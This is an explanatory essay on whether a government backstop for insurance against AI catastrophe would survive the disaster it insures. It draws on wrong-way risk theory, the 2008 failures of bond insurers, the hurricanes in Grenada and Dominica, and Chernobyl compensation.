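# Whether a state that insures against AI catastrophe could still pay after one

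## How an insured disaster can also disable its insurer

Governments have long backed private insurers against losses too large for any company to pay, such as those from nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. Under this kind of *state backstop*, companies and their insurers pay up to a set amount, and the government pays the rest. Several proposals would extend the arrangement to catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The government would be the *guarantor*, the party that promises to pay if the loss occurs, and its promise has value only if it can still pay afterwards. That is doubtful for some disasters, because one big enough to reach the government's share might also cut its tax revenue, shut the markets where it borrows, or put its payment offices out of action. People in finance call this *wrong-way risk*, the danger that a guarantor is most likely to fail just when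 it owes the most.

### Private money first, public money last

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a detailed version of the idea in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper recommends that Congress prepare a scheme that divides losses into three layers, each with a different payer. Companies and their insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million. A pool funded by the AI industry would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The federal government would cover losses above that. The scheme is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents.

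CSIS credits the amounts to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 industry report with 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. In the report, however, the figures describe the nuclear scheme, in which ordinary insurers cover $500 million and the nuclear industry's collective layer comes to about $13 billion. For AI, the report shows a tower of coverage whose proportions are marked as illustrative. It estimates that private markets could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, and that governments would have to supply most of the capacity beyond that. The AI amounts are therefore best read as orders of magnitude, and CSIS itself puts more weight on the sequence in which parties pay than on the exact figures.

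The order matters because it keeps AI companies' and insurers' own money at stake. Both documents prefer it to the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after September 2001, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy. CSIS would also make the commitment in stages, because Congress cannot set its size sensibly without data on AI incidents. It would define the trigger in the statute by specifying what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be, and which official certifies it.

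US law had no such backstop by the autumn of 2026. The federal government had taken no position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract, according to CSIS. State regulators made those decisions and had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies covered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

In mid-October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wanted to hold developers financially responsible under existing law, which they thought would work better than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. Courts still have few precedents for deciding whether the developer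 or the user of a rogue system should pay.

A policy that relies on lawsuits works only if defendants have enough money to pay. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported insurance at about $300 million. A company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in harm would probably be *judgment-proof*, meaning it couldn't pay the damages it owed and so wouldn't be deterred by them. Victims would bear the unpaid share, or the government would if it chose to help. With a backstop, the government promises in advance to help.

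### Why the state is the usual last payer

A private insurer can draw on its reserves, its own reinsurance, and whatever investors will still lend it after a bad year. A government can raise taxes, borrow against future taxes and cut other spending, spreading a loss across a whole population and over decades. Trout and colleagues describe the government as society's *de facto* insurer of last resort, whether it wants to be or not, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. If it explicitly promises to cover losses, it can at least ask for something in return, such as security requirements or premiums.

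The economist Steven Shavell points out that even an ideal private market would leave very large risks partly uncovered. After a disaster, relief may therefore be worth more to the victims than some public goods are to everyone. If so, the government can increase welfare by moving money from those goods to relief.

The classic case for public risk-bearing comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who published it in 1970. They argued that when the public carries a project's risk through the tax system, the total cost of bearing that risk is close to nothing, so the government can judge the project by its expected value alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them on the mechanism: the result comes from spreading one risk over many people, and pooling many different projects plays no part in it. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009), in *Natural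 Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*, write the theorem as a limit:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n\left[a - U^{-1}\big(E[U(a + X/n)]\big)\right] = 0$$

Here *n* is the number of taxpayers, *a* is each one's income, and *X* is the risky part of the project's return, which averages zero. *U* converts income into satisfaction, *U*⁻¹ converts it back, and *E* is the expected value. The square bracket is the sum one taxpayer would give up to be rid of an *n*th share of the risk. For small gambles, that sum grows with the square of the stake, so doubling the number of taxpayers cuts the sum for each by about three quarters and the total by about half. The total approaches zero as the number of taxpayers grows.

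The argument needs each person's share to be small. It also needs the project's return to have nothing to do with what people earn otherwise. Arrow and Lind said as much: Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, quote their requirement that returns be "independent of other components of national income". Arrow and Lind thought this plausible for many public investments. For a guarantee against catastrophe it looks much less so, and a standard approximation shows how much depends on it. Let *Y* be a taxpayer's other income and *A* a measure of how strongly people dislike risk. If the cost of risk to one person is half of *A* times the variance of that person's income, then adding the project costs all *n* taxpayers together about

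$$A\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + \frac{A\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2n}$$

The second term is Arrow and Lind's, and it shrinks as the population grows. The first term measures how far the project's return and people's other income move together, and it does not contain *n*. Spreading a bill over more people therefore does not remove the extra burden of paying it when everyone is already poorer. For this reason, Baumstark and Gollier, in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, confine the result to projects whose returns are independent of the economy's systematic risk.

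A loss that a large, rich country can absorb may be too much for a small, poor one. Hochrainer and Pflug compare the 2002 floods in Germany with Hurricane Mitch in Honduras. The floods did about €9.2 billion of direct damage, and the German government raised more than it needed, mainly through taxes. The hurricane did about $2 billion of damage, or some $320 for each of Honduras's 6.2 million people. More than half of them lived below the poverty line, and extra taxation was not feasible. In the United States, a $100 billion loss would also come to around $300 a person, which Americans could bear far more easily than Hondurans. A $10 trillion loss, roughly Trout and colleagues' estimate of the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 to the United States, would come to about $30,000 a person.

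Hochrainer and Pflug also object that the total cost of risk need not fall to zero, however many people share it. They prove this for cases where the value of public assets has a kink, meaning that a given amount of damage does more harm than the last equal amount of investment did good. This happens because a government with a limited budget builds the most useful roads it can, whereas a disaster destroys roads at random.

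In 1977, Foldes and Rees showed in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that the tax system can create the dependence that the theorem rules out. Even if a project's return is unrelated to people's gross incomes, it can become tied to their disposable incomes once tax rates adjust to it. They judged that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

A government that can borrow more cheaply than anyone else still can't carry every risk cheaply, as Lucas and Phaup illustrate with an example. A government borrows $100 at 5 percent and buys shares that return 20 percent in a boom and lose 2 percent in a recession. In the boom, it ends the year $15 ahead. In the recession, it ends $7 short, and the public has to cover the loss through higher taxes, spending cuts or more debt. The loan was safe for the lender because taxpayers had taken over the risk.

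Even if the backstop never pays out any cash, taxpayers still carry the risk, and a private insurer would charge for that. The CSIS paper leaves out this cost when it says that, if optimists about private AI insurance are right, the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing.

### The formula for wrong-way risk

Arrow and Lind asked what a public risk costs when the state does pay. Banks have had to price the risk that a company goes bankrupt and cannot pay them what it promised. *Counterparty Risk FAQ* (Brigo, 2011) illustrates the worst form of this risk with an airline. A bank agrees to pay the airline a fixed sum, and the airline agrees to pay the bank the market price of oil. When the price of oil rises, the airline owes the bank more. Its fuel bill also rises, which makes bankruptcy more likely. The airline therefore owes the bank most when it is least able to pay.

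The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international capital rules for banks, defines two kinds of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when counterparties' probability of default is positively correlated with general market risk factors, such as interest rates or share prices. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the exposure to one counterparty is positively correlated with that counterparty's own probability of default because of the nature of the transactions between them.

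An AI disaster that sets off a slump produces claims, and the slump weakens the government's ability to pay everything it owes, including pensions as well as AI claims. What the government insures can create a second, more specific link. If it covers AI-enabled attacks on banks and payment systems, an attack that produces claims would also hit the systems the government uses to borrow and pay. This link would remain even if the rest of the economy held up.

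The usual measure is the *credit valuation adjustment* (CVA), the amount by which the possibility of default reduces the value of a contract. Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, give a formula for it, which in slightly simpler notation reads

$$\text{CVA} = (1-R)\int_0^T f(t)\; E\big[D_t \max(V_t, 0)\;\big|\;\tau = t\big]\; dt$$

The contract runs from today, time 0, to time *T*, and the guarantor defaults at time τ. *V*ₜ is the contract's value to the creditor at time *t*, and max(*V*ₜ, 0) replaces negative values with zero. *D*ₜ is the discount factor, which converts an amount at time *t* to its value today using the risk-free interest rate. *R* is the recovery rate, the fraction that creditors still get after a default. *f*(*t*) is the probability density of default, so *f*(*t*) d*t* is the chance that the guarantor defaults in a short interval d*t* at time *t*.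 *E* is again an average, here using the probabilities implied by market prices, and the integral sums over all times from 0 to *T*.

The vertical bar means "given that the guarantor defaults at time *t*". If the size of the debt is unrelated to the default, this condition makes no difference and Brigo and Vrins drop it, leaving the plain average of the contract's value at each date. If the debt tends to be large when the guarantor defaults, the conditional average is higher than the plain one and the adjustment grows.

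In the opposite case, called *right-way risk*, the guarantor is stronger when it owes more, which reduces the adjustment. A government whose tax base grows with the AI industry might have right-way risk for ordinary accidents, since a booming industry would cause more of them and also pay more tax.

Suppose a guarantee pays only after a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. The guarantor has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting in any year, and pays nothing if it does. Ten thousand such years would contain about 100 disasters and 50 defaults. If disasters and defaults are independent, they coincide about once in 20,000 years, and 0.5 percent of the promised payouts fail. If every default falls in a disaster year, half of the promised payouts fail. The two cases have the same overall default rate, 0.5 percent, but differ in the *conditional default probability*, the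 chance that the guarantor fails to pay given that the insured disaster has happened.

Turlakov (2012), in *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, measures the strength of such a link by a ratio, λ, the conditional probability divided by the ordinary one. He suggests sorting counterparties into classes with λ at 1, 10 or 100. The classes give the following results for the example, with a promise to pay $100 billion after the disaster.

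| λ | Conditional default probability | Expected unpaid claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no default ever falls in a disaster year) | 0% | $0 |
| 1 (independence) | 0.5% | $5 million |
| 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| 100 (every default falls in a disaster year) | 50% | $500 million |

A guarantor that never failed would pay out an average of $1 billion a year, so the case in the last row halves the value of the promise.

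Nobody can look up λ. An analyst can estimate a government's overall default probability from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, but can't tell from that price in what kind of year the default would come. Two governments with the same credit standing could therefore offer AI guarantees of very different value. Turlakov thinks it is nearly impossible to calibrate any such model well for a large portfolio. He distrusts everyday correlations as a guide to extreme events, and prefers to specify particular disasters and work out the effects of each.

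A standard surcharge would not solve the problem either. Bank regulators had considered calculating the adjustment as if there were no dependence and then multiplying it by a fixed number. Brigo objects that the right multiplier varies a great deal with the asset, the volatility and the model, and that a fixed one could produce nasty surprises in a systemic crisis.

### Guarantors that failed in 2008

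Before the financial crisis of 2008, Ambac and MBIA, the largest American bond insurers, had top credit ratings and looked almost free of default risk. They had long guaranteed municipal bonds, and had gone on to guarantee securities that depended on home loans. When US house prices fell, the expected claims on those securities rose, and so did doubts about whether the two companies could pay them. Both had lost their top ratings by the end of June 2008. The mortgage collapse had greatly weakened the guarantees that investors had bought as protection against it.

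American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, had sold similar protection through credit default swaps. As mortgage securities lost value and AIG's own credit rating fell, the contracts required it to hand over more collateral than it could raise. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it $85 billion, and further public support followed. The banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid because a larger guarantor, the US government, supported it.

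A large state has no comparable rescuer. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in difficulty, but the United States is its largest shareholder, and the fund's total lending capacity of about $1 trillion would cover only a couple of months of US federal spending.

### Three ways a state can fail to pay

Claimants need a guarantor with *payout capacity*, the real resources it can hand over within a stated period after the disaster. A state can lose this capacity if its revenue, borrowing or administration fails, and a disaster may ruin one of these without damaging the others.

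A disaster can reduce the state's tax revenue by more than the guarantee was meant to cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an AI disaster with around $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. Federal taxes bring in roughly 17 cents for each dollar of output. If output fell by $3 trillion, the Treasury would lose about $500 billion in revenue, five times the direct damage. The estimate relies on scenarios for cyber catastrophes and on the economic aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, so the ratio of lost revenue to direct damage is very uncertain.

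Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies since the launch of ChatGPT. They warn that no insurer could fully shield itself from a crash, because even one with no AI policies would lose money on its investments. A state would face much the same problem, since its revenue would fall with the profits and capital gains it taxes.

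The United States has its best record in borrowing. Turlakov describes how a bank's cost of funds can jump in the same crisis that forces it to post more collateral. In the autumn of 2008 the US government had the opposite, right-way risk. Frightened investors bought its bonds, and its borrowing costs fell while its commitments grew. An AI accident that merely scared investors out of technology shares might well have the same effect. But an attack that stopped banks from trading or settling payments would leave the government without a working market in which to sell bonds, whatever investors thought of its credit. As CSIS reports, the IMF warned in May 2026 that AI-driven cyberattacks had become a threat to financial stability. The central bank could buy the bonds itself, but the new money would not supply the goods claimants need, so the *real payment*, compensation measured by what it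 buys, could still fall short.

Administrative failure can stop payment even when there is plenty of money. Officials have to identify the claimant, verify the loss, decide whether the law covers the event, and send the funds, which takes records, staff and working networks. Trout and colleagues recount that Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a demonstration. Tax and benefit databases are unlikely to be better defended. Claims over AI failures also depend on technical logs. Without them, Trout and colleagues observe, an adjuster has little more than the policyholder's own account. An attack that causes the loss may well erase the logs too.

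For someone who needs housing or medicine in the first month after a disaster, a late payment can be nearly as bad as a refusal. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion of losses from the June 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because the insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war. According to CSIS, they settled in January 2024, one day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. The settlement came six and a half years after the attack, even though the courts were open and the banks were working throughout.

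## Grenada and Dominica: hurricanes that cost more than a year's national income

Hurricane Ivan struck Grenada in September 2004, and Hurricane Maria struck Dominica in September 2017. Official assessments put the cost of each storm at at least twice the country's yearly output. Few other states have faced a loss larger than a year's output. The governments of both small Caribbean states kept working, and both islands rebuilt, largely with money and goods from abroad.

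### Ivan and the Grenadian budget

The Organization of Eastern Caribbean States estimated Ivan's damage at $900 million, or 200 percent of Grenada's gross domestic product (GDP). Damage from disasters over 30 years averaged about 2 percent of GDP, according to the transcript of a forum held six months after the storm (IMF, 2015). *Sovereign Debt Restructurings in Grenada* (Asonuma, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that about two thirds of Ivan's damage was to housing, and that only 30 percent of the housing had any insurance. If insured and uninsured houses were damaged equally, uninsured owners lost about $420 million, nearly a year of national income.

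Output fell much less than the damage might suggest. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* on Grenada put the drop at 3 percent in 2004, when forecasters had expected 4 percent growth. The damage figure counts houses, roads and nutmeg trees that had taken decades to build or grow, while GDP counts one year's production, and most of the year had passed when Ivan arrived. GDP also includes rebuilding. The economy grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year from 2004 to 2008 (Eastern Caribbean Central Bank 2023), but it shrank in two of those five years. A second hurricane, Emily, interrupted the rebuilding in 2005.

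However, a government pays its bills mostly out of yearly income, and Grenada's tax collection stalled just as its bills rose. The government cut nonessential spending and struggled to pay wages. Foreign donors pledged $150 million, equal to 34 percent of GDP but only a sixth of the damage, and the IMF lent $4.4 million in emergency funds.

The government then put off most of its austerity measures until 2008 so it could repair roads and public buildings. After that, it planned to run a surplus, not counting interest payments. Instead it ran deficits averaging 3 percent of GDP from 2006 to 2012.

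### How much of the debt was older than the storm

On 1 October 2004, within a month of Hurricane Ivan, Grenada's government announced that it could not sustain its debts and would seek its creditors' cooperation. Most of those debts predated the hurricane. Public debt had risen from 35 percent of GDP in 1999 to 80 percent in 2002, as the government borrowed to counter a slowdown. In June 2002 it had sold a $100 million bond, equal to nearly a quarter of GDP, at 9.5 percent interest. In May 2004, four months before the storm, an IMF mission had warned that the government's budget measures would probably not make the debt sustainable.

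Asonuma and colleagues put the debt at 95 percent of GDP for 2004 in the same series. It had risen by 60 percentage points since 1999, with 45 of those points added before 2003. They also cite an earlier IMF estimate of 130 percent for the end of 2004. That would make the rise in the storm year much larger, but the 2002 debt would still account for more than half of the total. Ivan led Grenada to stop paying a debt that it could already barely service.

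Grenada's government missed interest payments in December 2004. In November 2005 it offered to exchange its old bonds and commercial loans for new bonds due in 2025, and holders of 91 percent of the eligible debt accepted. The government issued about $248 million of the new bonds, with interest that started at 1 percent and rose in steps to 9 percent. The exchange saved it about $93 million over five years, roughly a tenth of what the storm had destroyed. Creditors abroad held about 70 percent of the eligible debt, so the rest of the relief came from lenders in Grenada, many of whom the hurricane had presumably hurt too. Taiwan's Export-Import Bank, the largest foreign government lender, refused to settle, sued in 2006 and won a judgment the next year.

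The exchange left the principal untouched, so it could succeed only if the economy grew faster than the debt. The government expected debt to fall to 60 percent of GDP by 2015. Instead, it passed 100 percent after the global financial crisis, and Grenada defaulted again in March 2013. The second exchange, in November 2015, cut the face value of most of the bonds by half, in two stages. Asonuma and colleagues calculate that creditors' combined losses from the two exchanges were equivalent to giving up 51 percent of the present value of their claims in 2005, rather than the 35 percent they gave up then. The first exchange addressed Grenada's shortage of cash but not the fact that it owed more than it could repay.

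### A measured trigger and a pause in payments

In 2007, three years after Ivan, Caribbean governments set up a regional risk pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF). Each member pays a premium in proportion to the risk it transfers, and can buy up to about $100 million of cover for each type of hazard (Reinsurance News, *CCRIF pays $19m to Dominica for Hurricane Maria claims*, 2017).

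The policies are *parametric*, meaning that they pay according to measurements of the event. After a hurricane, the pool feeds data on wind and storm surge into a model that it and the member agreed on beforehand. The model estimates the government's loss, and if the estimate passes the level in the policy, the pool pays without inspecting the damage. When Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica in 2025, the government knew within three days that it could count on $70.8 million, the Insurance Journal (2025) reported. But a government whose real loss exceeds the model's estimate has to bear the difference.

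CCRIF keeps part of the risk and passes the rest to international reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. This works because a hurricane season rarely ruins all the members at once and the reinsurers' capital is mostly invested far from the Caribbean.

Grenada's 2015 bonds contain a *hurricane clause*, which allows the government to postpone payments after a severe storm without defaulting. Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction* describes how Grenada and its creditors considered wind speed and other measures before choosing a CCRIF payout as the trigger. The government can postpone one half-yearly payment if the loss modeled by the pool exceeds $15 million, and two if it exceeds $30 million. It repays the postponed amounts over the bond's remaining life and can use the clause three times. The Paris Club, a group of creditor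 governments, accepted a weaker version under which its members promise only to consider relief.

Grenada first used the clause after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, postponing two bond payments worth just over $12.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Beryl-Battered Grenada Becomes First to Utilize Government Bond Hurricane Clause* (2024). GFDRR, a disaster fund that the World Bank manages, put the damage at $218 million, or 16.5 percent of GDP, in its *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2024). CCRIF paid about $44 million, which ReliefWeb describes as its largest payout up to then and its first to Grenada. The government also drew $20 million from a credit line it had arranged for disasters, according to the World Bank's *In the eye of the storm* (2024).

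Together these sources supplied about $76 million, equal to 35 percent of the damage. Grenada was also in better financial shape than in 2004. The IMF (2025) notes that the country's debt had been falling before Beryl, helped by a surge in revenue from selling citizenship to foreigners.

The same $76 million would have covered about 8 percent of Ivan's damage. A borrower can postpone only what it owes, so one use of the clause could free at most 2.6 percent of GDP. Asonuma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think insurance or a catastrophe bond would better suit a loss on Ivan's scale. The clause also brings in outside money only to the extent that the bondholders live abroad. Postponing a payment to a Grenadian pension saver moves the shortage from the government to that saver.

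### Maria and who paid for it

The Government of Dominica's *Post-Disaster Needs Assessment* (2017), coordinated by the World Bank, reports that Hurricane Maria caused $931 million of damage to houses, roads and other assets and another $380 million in lost production and added costs. The total, $1.31 billion, equaled 226 percent of the previous year's GDP. Maria damaged about 90 percent of the island's houses and destroyed 4,700 of them.

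The storm also damaged the parliament building, the High Court registry and 11 of the 17 police stations. For three days amateur radio was the only telecommunications service that worked. An office that had to check individual claims could hardly have opened that week.

The assessment projected that tax revenue would fall by more than 30 percent, or about 5 percent of GDP, in the fiscal year of the storm. That implies that taxes had brought in about 16 percent of GDP, so Maria cost about 14 years of tax revenue. The government had run a surplus of 13 percent of GDP two years earlier. The assessment expected a deficit of 3 percent in the year of the storm and 13 percent the year after, as the government kept paying its staff and spent more on relief and repairs. The IMF (2018) confirmed that tax revenue fell after the storm, and found that grants and citizenship sales made up part of the gap.

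Output recovered sooner than forecast. The assessment projected a fall of up to 16 percent in 2018, and the IMF's *Dominica* (2018) still projected a fall of 14 percent and a recovery of about five years. The Caribbean Development Bank estimated that the hurricane caused a contraction of 9.5 percent, and its *Country Economic Review 2018* recorded growth of 0.5 percent in 2018, led by reconstruction. Public debt fell that year, although the budget was in deficit.

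The strain later showed in public investment, which had averaged 15 percent of GDP over five years. The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2019) projected that the government would have room for only 4 percent by 2023, with debt still around 80 percent of GDP.

CCRIF promised Dominica $19.3 million within 14 days of the storm (CCRIF 2017). The money arrived when the government needed it most, but it came to 1.5 percent of the total cost, or 2 percent of the physical damage. After Beryl, CCRIF covered about 20 percent of Grenada's damage. Each member buys a limited amount of cover, so once a disaster's cost exceeds that amount, CCRIF's share shrinks as the cost grows.

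The rest came from many sources:

- Donors had pledged $9.5 million in grants by the time of the assessment. They included Britain, the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and several Caribbean neighbors, Grenada among them. A year later some pledges of aid remained unfulfilled, according to the Caribbean Development Bank.
- Foreign governments and relief agencies sent food, water, roofing materials and aircraft, and some neighboring countries took in Dominicans who had lost their homes.
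- The government held deposits of about 21 percent of GDP, or roughly $120 million, six times the CCRIF payout. The earlier surpluses behind such savings had relied on sales of citizenship.
- Private insurers were due to pay substantial claims on houses and other buildings. Banks suspended loan repayments for three months, and international lenders financed part of the later investment.
- Households drew on their savings and went without. The assessment expected consumption to fall by a quarter and the poverty rate to rise from 28.8 to 42.8 percent.

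The families in the last group had no contract with anyone. They absorbed whatever the other payers did not cover.

### Help from undamaged economies

The Dominica High Commission's *National Vision for Resiliance* explains why the damage was even worse than the 226 percent figure suggests: "There are no areas of stability or refuge" from which to supply the rest of the island. A larger country usually has such areas. When a hurricane hits Florida, trucks arrive from Georgia and taxpayers in Ohio share the cost. Dominica had to look abroad for both supplies and money.

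National accounts show what that region supplied. Leaving aside goods already in store, a country's spending in a given year obeys the identity

$$C + I + G = Y + (M - X)$$

where *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government purchases, *Y* is output, *M* is imports and *X* is exports. If a disaster reduces *Y*, people can rebuild without cutting consumption or public services only if imports rise relative to exports. In Dominica the gap became enormous. According to the IMF's 2019 statement, the current account deficit, roughly what a country spends abroad beyond what it earns there, exceeded 40 percent of GDP in 2018.

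Insurance payouts, grants, loans and government savings helped pay for those imports, but people in other countries had to make and ship the roofing sheets. The ports reopened within days of the storm. If they had stayed shut, or if foreign factories had stopped too, the same money would have bought much less.

The islands were so small that this help cost the outside world almost nothing. For the United States, aid worth 34 percent of GDP, the share that donors pledged to Grenada, would come to about $10 trillion, far more than the IMF could lend. The country would not need such aid after a disaster confined to a few states or industries, because the rest of its economy could provide the kind of help that foreigners gave Dominica.

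An AI disaster might hit many countries at once, because their companies and governments depend on the same models, cloud services and software. The United States, China and the European Union together produce about three fifths of the world's output. If all three needed help on the scale of Grenada's pledges, the remaining countries would have to give up about half of their output while also losing their biggest customers. A risk pool like CCRIF would not solve the problem, because most of its members would claim at once and its reinsurers hold much of their money in the same three economies.

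For the world as a whole, *M* − *X* is zero, so the world can use only what it still produces or has in store. That might be enough after an attack that erased bank records but left farms, factories and power stations running. Governments would have to work out who owned what and how to pay people, which would be hard but would need few extra goods. After a pandemic, or a long failure of the power grids in all three economies, output would fall, and no undamaged economy would be large enough to make up the difference.

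## Chernobyl and Fukushima: nuclear compensation from a failing state and a solvent one

Grenada and Dominica depended on foreign economies many times their own size, but after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the main payer was a large state whose economy was mostly undamaged. The Soviet Union broke up five years after Chernobyl, and inflation and budget cuts took away much of the compensation it had promised victims. Japan's government is still funding Fukushima compensation after fifteen years.

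### Benefits for seven million people

On 26 April 1986, an explosion during a safety test destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine and started a fire that burned for about ten days. More than 70 percent of the fallout landed in neighboring Belarus, according to the World Bank's *Belarus* (2002).

The Soviet government resettled people from the worst areas and promised benefits to them, to the clean-up workers, and to people who stayed on contaminated land. UNDP and UNICEF's *The Human Consequences of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (2002), a study based on a month of fieldwork, explains that Soviet practice was to compensate people for exposure to a risk, whether or not it had injured them. A healthy family in a mildly contaminated village could therefore qualify. The benefits included cash, free medicine, free travel and holidays in sanatoria. Belarusian and Russian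 law eventually listed more than 70 benefits, and Ukrainian law more than 50.

The Soviet Union spent $18 billion on the accident between 1986 and 1991, about a third of it on helping victims. By the end of 2000, its successors counted 7.2 million people as affected: 3.3 million in Ukraine, 2.1 million in Russia and 1.8 million in Belarus, where they made up nearly a fifth of the population.

The three republics' parliaments passed their own benefit laws in the first half of 1991. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, each new state had to pay for the people on its own territory. Russia took over the Soviet foreign debt in return for Soviet assets abroad, but no state took over the full cost of Chernobyl. Belarus and Ukraine demanded compensation from Russia. A decade later, the World Bank found that Belarus had paid its own Chernobyl costs, with little help from donors.

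The Soviet Union had spread the cost over about 290 million people, and Belarus had to spread the largest share of the damage over 10 million. Arrow and Lind's case for public risk-bearing depends on each person's share being small, which was roughly true of the Soviet Union in 1986 but not of Belarus in 1992.

### What the promises were worth by 2000

In 1991, Belarus spent 22.3 percent of its budget on the Chernobyl accident. UNDP and UNICEF give the figures for the next nine years, along with Ukraine's spending in dollars.

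| Year | Share of Belarus's national budget | Ukraine's Chernobyl spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 16.8% | $511 million |
| 1993 | 12.6% | $436 million |
| 1994 | 9.6% | $756 million |
| 1995 | 6.9% | $638 million |
| 1996 | 7.3% | $835 million |
| 1997 | 10.9% | $939 million |
| 1998 | 9.9% | $585 million |
| 1999 | 8.7% | $372 million |
| 2000 | 6.6% | $333 million |

Belarus introduced an emergency tax in 1992 to pay for its Chernobyl programmes. By 1994 the tax was 18 percent of wages at all non-agricultural firms, but it covered only 65 percent of the planned spending. Businesses complained that it priced their products out of the market, and the government later cut it to 12 percent and then 5. By 2020, Chernobyl programmes took about 3 percent of the central budget, according to the state news agency BelTA in *Belarus spends heavily on Chernobyl programs*.

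Estimates of the total loss are far larger than what the governments spent. Belarus put its losses at $235 billion over 30 years, and Ukraine put its losses at $148 billion for 1986 to 2000. Both totals include indirect losses, such as farmland taken out of use and electricity the countries had to buy elsewhere. UNDP and UNICEF warn that the two governments used different methods and had to choose exchange rates during rapid inflation. Belarus still uses its figure, as Pozirk's *Management Academy assesses damage from Chernobyl accident at $235 billion* reports, and says it spent more than $19 billion from 1990 to 2025, which would be about 8 percent of the loss.

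Even the spending totals are doubtful. Official figures put Belarus's spending at more than $13 billion from 1991 to 2003. The World Bank calculated that central budget spending since 1993 equaled 18 percent of the country's 2001 GDP, which comes to little more than $2 billion. Its calculation leaves out the two years of heaviest spending, but most of the gap probably comes from the exchange rates. The budget shares in the table are more reliable than any of the dollar totals.

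The three states let inflation shrink the real value of the benefits without formally cancelling them. Ukrainian consumer prices rose about a hundredfold during 1993. At that pace, roughly 47 percent a month, a fixed payment that arrived a month late bought about a third less than one that arrived on time. In Belarus, the allowance for buying uncontaminated food had fallen to about $1.50 per person per month by 2001. Ukraine spent about $87 per registered person on social protection in 2000, less than half the 1997 level, although part of the drop reflects its currency's fall against the dollar.

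Governments also fell short on benefits in kind. Children and their accompanying parents in Belarus were entitled to 700,000 months of health holidays a year, but the state provided around 300,000. Russia's Bryansk region built 62 percent of the housing and 14 percent of the schools it needed for relocated families. Local authorities eventually pooled some of the smallest cash payments and spent them on medical and communal services, according to the Chernobyl Forum (2005), a joint body of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

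Some claimants went to court. Anatoly Burdov, a Russian who had worked in the clean-up, sued over unpaid benefits in 1997 and won. The welfare office said it had no money to pay the judgment, and it paid him only in March 2001, four years after he won. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor, holding that a state cannot use a lack of funds as an excuse for not paying a court-ordered debt.

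The slump also produced more claims. As wages and public services collapsed, registering as a Chernobyl victim became the only way for many people to get an income or medicine. Ukraine counted 200 people as permanently disabled by the accident in 1991, 64,500 in 1997 and 91,219 in 2001. Some had presumably fallen ill slowly or registered late, but UNDP and UNICEF link the growth in claims to poverty. The same economic crisis therefore increased what the governments owed and reduced the revenue they had to pay it, much like what bank regulators call general wrong-way risk.

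### Did Chernobyl bring down the Soviet Union?

Wrong-way risk, in the strict sense, requires the insured disaster itself to weaken the guarantor. If the Soviet state was going to fail anyway, its default on what it owed the victims of Chernobyl was unrelated to the accident.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl, even more than his own reforms, was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. The argument for this is mainly political. The government announced the accident late and then released information selectively. Public anger at the secrecy strengthened the opposition in Ukraine and Belarus and pushed Gorbachev to loosen censorship. Protests about Chernobyl were among the first that Ukrainians could hold openly, and Ukraine's vote for independence in December 1991 made the union impossible to save.

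The financial argument is much weaker. Spending of $18 billion over six years comes to $3 billion a year, well under 1 percent of Soviet output. The budget deficit grew to around 9 percent of output by 1988, and Chernobyl can account for only a small part of that. The price of oil, the country's main export, had roughly halved in 1986.

Separatism was not strongest where the fallout was heaviest, either. In a March 1991 referendum, 83 percent of voters in Belarus, the worst-hit republic, chose to preserve the union, a larger share than in Russia or Ukraine. The six republics whose governments refused to hold the vote were the three Baltic states, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova, all outside the most contaminated area.

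On this evidence, the accident probably hastened a collapse that had other main causes. UNDP and UNICEF put more emphasis on how the collapse and the hyperinflation that followed worsened the accident's consequences.

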